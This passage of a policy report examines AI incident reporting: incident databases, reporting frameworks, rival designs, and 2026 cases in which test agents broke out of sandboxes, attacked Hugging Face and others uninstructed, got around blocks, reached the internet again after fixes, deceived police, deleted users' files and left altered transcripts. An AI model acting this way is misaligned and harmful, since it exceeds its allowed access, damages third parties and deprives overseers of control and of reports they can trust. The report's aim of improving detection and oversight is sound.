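On 28 July 2026 Reuters reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also compromised a customer of Modal. To add a story to the AI Incident Database, a contributor enters its title, author, date, web address and full text, and an editor searches the existing records for the same event. Because the Modal compromise was part of the same attack, the Reuters story joined a Guardian report in the database's record of the Hugging Face break-in. A later lawsuit over the break-in would normally go in the same record.

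Editors write the record's title and a description of about 500 characters. They name the system, its developer, the organisation using it and whoever was harmed. When they can, they date the record by when the event happened, and they use words such as "reportedly" for claims that nobody has established.

The OECD's monitor has an entry with the same date, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026). A language model wrote the entry's summary and the explanation of its label. The summary gets the main facts right but repeats the press's description of the agent as "rogue". The OECD warns readers not to present the monitor's contents as its official views.

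These records would help an official find out that the attack happened and who was involved, but in July they would not have shown why the agents attacked. METR needed thousands of internal messages to work that out.

### What the records can show

The records are useful for finding harms that recur in different places. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) grouped the 148 records that editors added from May to July. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27, political influence operations for 25, and false material in formal records for 19. The last group included several court filings with citations that AI had invented. A court administrator could use these filings to argue for checking citations before a judge relies on them.

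Only 11 of the 148 records fell under AI agents and cybersecurity, the subject of most of the year's government activity. Editors processed several of the July cases too late to include them in this group, so the share may differ in the next one. An agency that studied only escaped agents would still miss most of the incidents people report to the database.

Public records can also preserve cases that no developer has reported. In one case, researchers linked a large number of malicious packages on RubyGems, a registry of software components, to OpenAI's agents. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 packages. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI confirmed some use of the platform but had not verified the claims about malicious uploads, and RubyGems could not confirm that AI had written the packages. A regulator that waited for the developer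 to establish the facts might have no record of the case.

Record 1,828 came from the victim, the research organisation Epoch AI. In October, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch published an account of the incident but declined to name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved. The models were publicly available, so Trajectory Labs may have known far more about the incident than the models' developers did.

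The number of records in an incident database does not measure how often incidents happen. Atherton noticed stories about manipulated election videos in Kosovo, then searched back through the local press and added many older cases. A map of the database would now make Kosovo look unusually dangerous because someone looked there. A database that relies on public sources also cannot include an incident until someone makes it public, so it could not have listed the June Medicare breach until September.

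The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the stories in the OECD's monitor into 14 themes and describes whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent. This measures what journalists are writing about, which can help a government decide where to look.

### A common form for reports

Records would be easier to combine if everyone collected the same facts. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm, the people affected and the setting in which the system operated. The framework uses the OECD's definition of an incident, and countries can adapt it to their own laws. When the OECD launched its monitor, it argued that governments would need a central repository and a shared method even if only some made reporting compulsory.

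So far, the framework's main users are people who write standards and guidance. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, credits it with starting work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and at the International Organization for Standardization. The European Commission said it meant its draft guidance on serious incidents to align with the framework. But neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws require companies to use it, and the Commission's own template contains different questions. A common form would also not reveal incidents that nobody reports.

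### Reading incidents as public health data

Health agencies have long had to act on incomplete counts of disease. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to apply their methods to the AI Incident Database. They corrected for the delay between an event and its publication, allowed for the amount of media attention, and estimated exposure, meaning how widely people were using the technology. They then tried to place each kind of harm in one of six phases:

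| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded the harm, though it may still be happening |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and uncommon for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents continue at a high, steady rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but precautions have made them less frequent and severe |
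| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because precautions work |

An agency could watch for harms in the first two phases and send investigators to those that are expanding or continuing at a high rate.

The researchers tested the method on self-driving cars because California has better data on them. Companies testing the cars there must report collisions within ten days and disclose how far the cars have driven. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 (1 would be a perfect match). A month fell in the same phase in both series 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

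This is a demanding comparison because companies must tell the state about minor collisions that no journalist would cover. Still, it shows that software cannot reliably recover the pattern of collisions from press reports. The finding is more persuasive because McGregor, one of the researchers, had little reason to understate the value of his own database.

Calculating an incident rate requires mileage as well as incident counts. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so the rate per mile appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that the cars became safer.

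Abraham and colleagues then read the database's reports themselves, without using the state's figures. They identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the main changes in risk. They concluded that informed people can interpret records that an automated method cannot. This is plausible, but they presumably already knew the industry's history. A stronger test would give the same records to an independent panel.

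There is no official count for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. The researchers analysed 296 incidents and estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked the main deepfake tools, a rough guide to how many people use them. They found that risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. This last period counted as "mitigated" under the six-phase rules, but the researchers overrode the label because they had found no action that had brought the risk down. The method therefore still depends heavily on judgement.

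The two cases also differ in who can respond. Uber suspended its tests after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but thousands of people had copied the code for deepfake tools before any authority could act, and nobody can recall those copies.

### What people notice and monitors miss

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of Microsoft's generative AI incidents, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite. For Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The study used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024, which contained hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI.

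Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software. A monitor can easily detect an unresponsive server but may miss fluent answers that are wrong, which users often reported.

The sample is weaker evidence about harm to the public than the figure might suggest. Among the serious cases the researchers examined closely, 49.8% involved poor performance, 35.7% failed deployments and only 14.5% bad output. The AI Incident Database would exclude most ordinary outages. The 38.3% includes incidents reported by Microsoft's own engineers as well as by customers and other outsiders. All the data come from one company and end in early 2024, and monitoring may have improved since. The study still supports giving users an easy way to report problems, especially bad answers.

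### When no developer is watching

Many recent records involve agents used by ordinary people and businesses. The AI Incident Database lists an OpenAI agent that reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory. In another record, Anthropic's Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 live project files, along with the history needed to restore earlier versions. These losses could ruin a small business, but they fall far short of the catastrophic harms covered by the American state laws.

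In those cases the developer ran the model and might have had some records. An open-weight model can run entirely on computers the developer doesn't control. Suppose an accounting firm downloads one, connects it to agent software and lets it reorganise clients' files. If the agent overwrites a year of tax records, the developer may never learn that the firm used its model. The firm would know, but it has a strong incentive to hide the mistake from its clients.

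Matias and Zhang argue that this gap is growing. They write that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents could work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Researchers have also shown that openly available models could power attacks that spread from one device to another.

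Their memo responds to New York's law, which covers developers based on their spending and computing power. They would instead judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. This makes sense, because a small model with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. But it would be harder to enforce. Regulators can set a threshold for computing operations, while thousands of firms might be unsure whether their agents were independent enough to count.

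Matias and Zhang also want reporting to extend along the supply chain, from the model's developer to the organisation that uses the agent. In the accounting example, the firm would report the lost records, and the maker of the agent software would report any fault it found. They call for independent reporting with strong rules on conflicts of interest, easier ways to file reports, and standards for reports and later analysis. They warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. The altered transcripts that METR found at OpenAI support this warning.

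### Where to spend limited attention

The main objection is that an agency with a small staff should begin with the most capable models, because their failures could do the greatest damage. Only a handful of companies build these models, so officials could get to know the people and systems involved, and the companies already keep detailed records. Investigating thousands of deleted folders would take experts away from cases like Hugging Face, and small firms would have to fill in forms that might not produce any useful lessons.

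McGregor would instead start with AI security incidents of every kind. Governments already know how to collect security data, and companies resist collecting it less than they resist collecting evidence of harm that could support a lawsuit. He accepts that governments could widen the scope later. His approach is politically realistic, but it would delay reporting of cases like the lost tax records and the visa applications, since neither involved an attack.

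The objection applies more to investigating incidents than to collecting reports. A government could accept short voluntary notices from any business, pay the operators of a public database to sort them, and reserve its investigators for frontier models and serious harm. It could also start by requiring its own agencies to record AI failures, which would impose nothing on private firms. McGregor told NIST's workshop that governments use AI extensively and so have their own interest in recording its failures.

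Serious incidents involving open models need more than a voluntary notice, because there may be no developer who can see the problem or switch the model off. Whoever runs the agent should therefore have a duty to report break-ins, whichever model it uses. The warning must then reach other people who have downloaded the same model or agent software. Sites that host these downloads could post the warning on the download page and send it to users who have left contact details.

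## The cases compared: what a coordinated response would require

The table applies three tests to five incidents from 2026. California's law and the EU's AI Act impose legal duties, while the federal definition of a control incident comes from voluntary guidance published after all five incidents. "Detection" means when the developer learned of the incident, and "notice" means when it contacted the affected organisation.

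| Incident | California: critical safety incident | EU: serious incident | Federal: control incident (voluntary) | Event to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to state officials: no injury | Unclear: a serious breach, but mostly by an unreleased model | Reportable: agents attacked an outside company uninstructed | About 10 days | Same day |
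| Medicare portal | Not reportable: no injury | Unclear: a breach by an internal research model | Reportable: the agent got around blocks uninstructed | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Gemini | Not reportable: no injury | Unclear: a breach during testing before release | Unclear: testers had told the model to hack | 8 to 12 weeks | Not public |
| Visa applications | Not reportable: no injury | Not reportable: no breach or serious harm | Reportable: the model used a real form in place of a practice copy | 4 to 5 months for the first, 1 to 2 months for the rest | 1 to 2 weeks |
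| Philadelphia tip | Not reportable: no injury, and the model deceived the police, not its developer | Not reportable: no serious harm | Unclear: the model broke only an implicit limit | 72 days | 9 days |

The dates for the Gemini case come from *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). The break-ins happened in May during tests run by Irregular, which notified the relevant developers in late July. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on 18 September. It had contacted the three companies by then but has not said when. Gemini's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It guessed passwords to enter one system, used credentials from a public repository to enter the other two, and stopped after identifying the companies as real. The federal definition depends on uninstructed actions, but Gemini was instructed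 to hack something.

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic contacted the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October. It also prints the White House task force's full statement, which dates the discovery to late September. The task force's demand would cover all five incidents, because it refers to "incidents involving their models" without defining an incident.

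### The gaps the cases share

Neither law clearly required a report on any of the five incidents. None meets California's test, because nobody was injured. The EU's test leaves more room for argument, but in three of the five cases the result depends on whether a cybersecurity breach counts and whether the research exemption applies. The voluntary definition covers three of the incidents and possibly all five.

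In the four cases with usable dates, detecting the incident seems to have taken longer than giving notice of it. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the time between discovery and notice (the table's last column), which matters most in the Medicare case. Faster detection depends on better monitoring and on warnings from others. Google learned of the Gemini incident from its tester, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching its records after the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face is the only affected organisation known to have detected the intrusion by itself. Quickly alerting every developer might therefore improve detection more than setting a stricter deadline for a company that has already found an incident.

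The delays in the table probably understate the problem, since somebody eventually found all five cases. The table also covers only three developers, and governments run such tests too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across ten evaluation runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

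Schwab and colleagues also cite Gomez and colleagues (2026), who compared the California and EU rules and found three gaps in both. Neither set of rules provides a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report, requires near misses to be reported, or provides a way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The first gap affects both the visa applications and Irregular's tests. One mistaken application is trivial, but 20 over several months suggest that nobody was watching. The break-ins at Irregular looked more serious once it was clear that the same contractor had tested models from four developers.

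### Nine requirements

Each requirement below answers a failure in at least one of the 2026 cases.

| Requirement | The failure behind it | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A known point of contact | OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to an inbox for security tips | One published number and address, with staff at all hours |
| Shared definitions and severity levels | OpenAI decided by its own threshold not to disclose attempts to get data from an Australian statistics agency | A common definition and a provisional scale that also counts repeated events |
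| Routing between agencies | Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email | A list, agreed beforehand, of who must hear about each kind of case |
| Authority to order action | Agents went on reading OpenAI's secrets for hours after the alert of 19 July | A power to pause tests for a limited time |
| Preserved logs | OpenAI erased its agents' messages when it rebuilt the package store | A duty to copy the evidence before restoring a system |
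| Means of tracing an agent to its operator | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it | Records of agents' outgoing connections that developers can search on request |
| Skilled investigators | METR had too much material to read and no power to demand what was missing | Permanent staff with a legal right to the records |
| Follow-up on fixes | OpenAI's agents found a new way to the internet about three days after the rebuild | A test of the fix before agents restart, and another some months later |
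| Rehearsal | On-call staff understood the alert of 27 June but let the test continue | Joint drills, including some at night and at weekends |

Unsettled definitions can delay every other part of a coordinated response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework for frontier AI and finds that the framework's use of "critical safety incident" raises the same problem as the federal cyber reporting law, which still has no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. Starting with a narrow reporting duty would avoid some of this delay.

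Tracing needs the most technical work. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to whoever is running it. One method is to attach a signed identifier to every request an agent sends to an outside system. The developer's network equipment would have to add it, because an agent trying to get around a block would have a reason to leave it off. With such an identifier, the State Department would have known at once who was filing the visa forms. It would probably have been less useful to Hugging Face, because the attackers had got out through a package store that OpenAI did not expect them to use.

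The alternative is a lookup service. A victim would give a central office the times and network addresses of an intrusion, and developers would search their records for matching connections. Telephone companies in the United States already trace illegal robocalls through a similar series of requests. A lookup would work even if the agent was trying to hide, but not if its traffic had passed through a relay that concealed its source. It also could not identify a person running an open-weight model at home.

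Who can order an action, and on how much evidence, should depend on how much disruption the order would cause. Pausing an internal test for two days wastes some computing time and delays a project. Withdrawing a public model, as Anthropic effectively had to do in June, also cuts off customers who may need it. A law could let an on-call official order a pause on limited evidence, but require a senior official and stronger evidence for a withdrawal.

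Rehearsal is probably the cheapest item on the list. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank possible improvements to AI security. They ranked response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness and the sharing of threat and incident information second for importance. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which would profit from several of its recommendations, including testing standards and audits. It does not list playbooks among those recommendations.

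### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose that early on a Sunday morning, an AI agent enters the computers that schedule pumps at a water company in Ohio. A developer in California is testing the agent in an environment built by a contractor. Suppose also that the United States has already set up a national incident desk, perhaps at CISA, and a separate investigation body.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
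|---|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. | An unfamiliar account changes two pump schedules, and the water company switches to manual control | The company's night supervisor |
| 2:35 | The company calls the desk, which opens a case and rates it 4 out of 5 because it involves drinking water | The desk's duty officer |
| 2:45 | The desk calls CISA's responders, the Environmental Protection Agency and Ohio's drinking water officials | The duty officer, from an agreed list |
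| 3:00 | The desk sends the intruder's network addresses to developers and testing firms without naming the victim | The duty officer, after checking with the FBI |
| 3:40 | An engineer at the developer finds a match, stops the test and copies the logs | The engineer, who needs no permission |
| 3:55 | The desk puts the developer's engineers on a call with the water company's | The duty officer |
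| 4:30 | The developer wants to keep six other tests running in the same environment, and the government orders a 48-hour pause | The agency's director on call, in writing |
| 6:00 | Water samples are normal, so residents get no warning | Ohio's drinking water officials |
| 9:00 | The contractor finds an open internet connection, and the desk alerts its other clients | The desk's technical lead |
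| 1 p.m. | The developer finds that the agent has stored files on a rented server in Ireland, and the desk calls its Irish counterpart | The duty officer |
| 5 p.m. | The water company returns to automatic control | The company's chief engineer, advised by CISA |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Investigators take the case, and the developer must show that its containment works before the pause ends | The head of the investigation body, and the agency's director |

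The water company acts before anyone knows that an AI system is involved, and it would do the same if the intruder were a criminal. The search for a match then takes 40 minutes, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI needed about a week to make the same connection.

The search could go wrong in several ways. If a foreign intelligence service were behind the intrusion, sending its network addresses to dozens of companies might warn it that the victim had noticed, so the duty officer checks with the FBI first. A mistaken match would stop a harmless test. If nobody found a match, CISA would keep responding as it would to any hostile attack, and the desk should ask again on Monday in case a developer with no weekend staff missed the message. A developer might also find a match and say nothing, so the request would need legal force and a penalty for a false answer.

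The order at 4:30 is the most debatable decision. The developer knows its six tests better than any official and may be right that they are safe. But it has just discovered an unknown connection in an environment it trusted, and it cannot yet rule out the same fault in the others. A short pause is reasonable, provided the developer can appeal on Monday and the order ends automatically unless somebody renews it.

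### The case for independent investigation

OpenAI and METR learned a lot by voluntarily investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI set the limits of METR's work. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that METR's report was good but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits of the leading developers. An auditor already working at OpenAI might have known whom to ask about the 27 June alert.

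The break-ins at Irregular are another argument for an outside inquiry. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that they had different expectations of how tests with internet access would run. Either side could therefore blame the other, and an inquiry run by one of them would have trouble settling the matter. An outsider with access to both sides' contracts, messages and network settings could establish what each had agreed to.

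A government has the same conflict of interest when its own tests go wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute has the skills to investigate an escaped agent, but it should not be the only body to examine its own 19 events.

The main difficulty is finding investigators. Few people can work out why a model behaved as it did, and most of them work for developers or depend on developers for access. A compulsory inquiry may also make engineers more cautious about what they say, and it can conflict with a criminal case that needs the same evidence. These are good reasons to investigate few incidents and to give investigators no power to punish, as in aviation, but weaker reasons to let developers choose which incidents are investigated. A government could reserve full investigations for cases where an agent has entered an essential service, agents have falsified their records, or the same fault has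 affected several companies.

### GovAI's recommendations

Kara's brief for GovAI makes seven recommendations for improving the state and EU rules:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents.
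5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have made the biggest difference in 2026, because all five incidents happened during tests or internal research and at least three nearly caused worse harm than they did. The first two might also have covered the takeover of OpenAI's package store, depending on how a law defined a near miss.

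Much of the rest depends on preserving data and tracing agents, since an investigator can do little if records are missing or the operator is unknown. The seven recommendations mostly concern what developers must do and what happens after a report. None covers the government's own readiness, so a country could adopt all seven and still have no one monitoring the inbox when an urgent report arrives.

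### Rival designs

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a voluntary alternative in which Congress would create a national hub at NIST for reports from companies, researchers and the public. The hub would use the OECD's broad definitions of incidents and hazards and require as little information as possible. Reporters could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and those who agreed to share a redacted version of their report could see other people's reports sooner. Staff could follow up credible threats and pass them to other departments.

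Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, well below the $73.9 million that the federal cyber reporting programme received in 2024. It would be good at collecting reports of minor failures that no law covers. It would be less suited to an emergency, because NIST could not order anyone to act, and staffing a desk around the clock might cost more than the estimate allows.

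*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a broader system. It would combine mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports on matters the law does not cover, and citizen reports from the public and journalists. One authority would set minimum requirements, and each agency would adapt them to its own field. An independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents. The paper also recommends exploring automated data collection, which could help with AI agents that leave thousands of records.

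The cases of 2026 support the hybrid, because no single source would have revealed them all. A victim detected the Hugging Face break-in, a developer found the Medicare breach, and a testing contractor told Google about Gemini. Outside researchers linked malicious RubyGems packages to OpenAI's agents. But reports from different sources can describe the same event, so somebody has to match them. Dixon and Frase leave many details, such as which incidents the law should cover, to later work.

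In July 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026) proposed a two-layer system for models that developers use internally. The first layer handles warnings. Developers' test teams, contractors, outside researchers and government testers would send reports to a government clearinghouse, which would sort them by severity and pass each one to one of four expert groups. The groups would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have prepared plans for steps such as isolating a network, and would take extreme cases to the National Security Council, which advises the president. A developer's staff could serve in a group but would have to step aside when its recusal rules required it.

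The second layer borrows from Basel III, the international rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Developers would have to take more precautions with riskier models, such as stricter isolation, more audits and slower deployment. One measure of risk is a model's effective compute-at-risk:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the highest in the industry. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.01 because it runs in a sandbox, would score 9 × 10²³. If it escaped and its reach rose to 0.3, the score would be 30 times as high.

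The calculation shows a weakness in the measure. OpenAI's agents ran in sandboxes, so a score based on their intended reach would have been lowest just before they broke out. Mehta partly allows for this by setting a minimum reach for the most capable models and recalculating the score whenever reach changes. But OpenAI did not know the reach had changed. The minimum would therefore have to be fairly high, or the score would have to include an estimate of how likely the sandbox is to fail.

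A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model fail, and gives more weight to independent experts with greater access. A hundred hours by a fully independent tester with complete access count as 100, but the same hours through an ordinary public interface count as 20. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders, so the system would need trials before a regulator relied on its scores.

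The designs differ most in who takes part and what a report sets in motion:

| Design | Who reports | Who receives reports | Compulsory? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Frontier developers | State and EU authorities | Yes | Independent investigation, checks on fixes and shared lessons |
| Croxton and colleagues | Companies, researchers and the public | NIST | No | Analysis, follow-up and partial publication |
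| Dixon and Frase | Organisations, individuals and the public | Independent bodies under common rules | In part | Root cause investigation of major incidents |
| Mehta | Developers, testers and researchers | A government clearinghouse | Not at first | Expert groups act on prepared plans |

Mehta has the best plan for the first day of an emergency, and GovAI has the best one for the months afterwards. The two plans could work together, with Dixon and Frase's open channels feeding both. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports, with technical help from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The bureau is a poor choice because it administers export controls, and Anthropic has already temporarily lost two models to an export-control directive.

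### One agency or many

A single agency gives companies one place to report incidents and can see patterns that cross industries. If a bank, a hospital and a power company each reported an odd failure to its own regulator, the regulators might not notice that all three used the same agent software. Experts are also scarce, so a dozen regulators could not each hire a team that understands why models fail.

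Sector regulators know how a failure affects the people who depend on a service. An AI specialist could explain why an agent changed a pump schedule but not whether the water was safe to drink. Regulators also have inspectors, legal powers and contacts that a new agency would need years to build. Even a broad agency has gaps. Croxton and colleagues doubted that CISA had the expertise to deal with algorithmic discrimination or with chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

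The British debate suggests a way to divide the work. The UK leaves most AI regulation to existing regulators. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, considers the lack of incident reporting a concerning gap in that approach. The centre wants the government to coordinate the response to major incidents where speed is critical, then investigate the causes and draw lessons for every sector.

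In the water company's case, the desk receives, routes and compares reports, while Ohio's officials decide about the water. This division works only if the desk has somebody to route reports to, so the desk should keep the cases that no regulator is responsible for, such as a false tip to a city police department.

### Required or voluntary

In all five incidents in the first table, the developer contacted the affected organisations although no law clearly required it to. This is the best evidence for voluntary reporting, since these companies had a great deal to lose. But The Wall Street Journal, not Google, first reported the Gemini break-ins, according to Sabin. The other four cases came to light after the Hugging Face break-in, when journalists, politicians and rivals were looking for similar ones. A company might be less forthcoming when it faces less scrutiny. OpenAI's four-week silence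 towards Services Australia also shows that a company can intend to disclose and still leave the victim exposed.

Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Under a purely mandatory system, a company can report what it must and stay silent about everything else. It is better to combine a narrow duty to report with an open voluntary channel. The duty would cover serious incidents and any unauthorised entry into another organisation's system, while engineers, victims and small firms could report anything else voluntarily.

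The scope of the duty matters as much as its legal force. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would treat frontier AI development as "security-critical", like civil nuclear power and aviation, and would legally require incident reporting, but only for AI systems after deployment. All five incidents arose in testing or internal research, and only the Philadelphia tip is known to have come entirely from a model already on sale. A law with that limit could miss most of what happened in 2026.

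### What other countries have built

Few countries have a working version of any of these designs. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Yet only 22% of the provisions are binding law. Four in five of the responsible bodies had their mandates before general-purpose AI existed, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find.

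Most commonly, countries add AI incident reporting to channels they built for something else, so the duty to report falls on the firms those channels already covered. For example, a bank whose AI system wrongly froze customers' accounts might have to tell its financial supervisor, while the model's developer would not have to report anything. This approach costs little and uses officials who know the industry. It works badly when the incident involves an agent that a foreign developer is testing. No local firm has deployed the agent, so only the victim could report the incident, and the victim may not have noticed it.

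The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries' readiness for risks from advanced AI. The conference is an international body based in Beijing, and researchers from China and the University of Cambridge led the assessment. Fewer than 30% of the countries (seven at most) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response, reviews after incidents and cross-border exercises were also notably weak. The assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it would have missed any confidential channels between governments and companies.

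Both surveys measure what governments have written down, which may differ from how they would perform in an emergency. When OpenAI's email arrived, Australia already had an AI Safety Institute and had tested its procedures for responding to hacks, but its officials still took days to understand what had happened.

Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps at home before they reach any international agreement. To prepare for incidents, a country without a frontier developer can set up a contact point, agree on how its agencies will route reports to each other, and hold drills. None of these steps requires power over a foreign company. Tracing agents and preserving their logs are harder, because the records are usually in the developer's home country. A smaller country could make both a condition of selling AI services to its government, or negotiate access with the United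 States and China, where most of the developers are.
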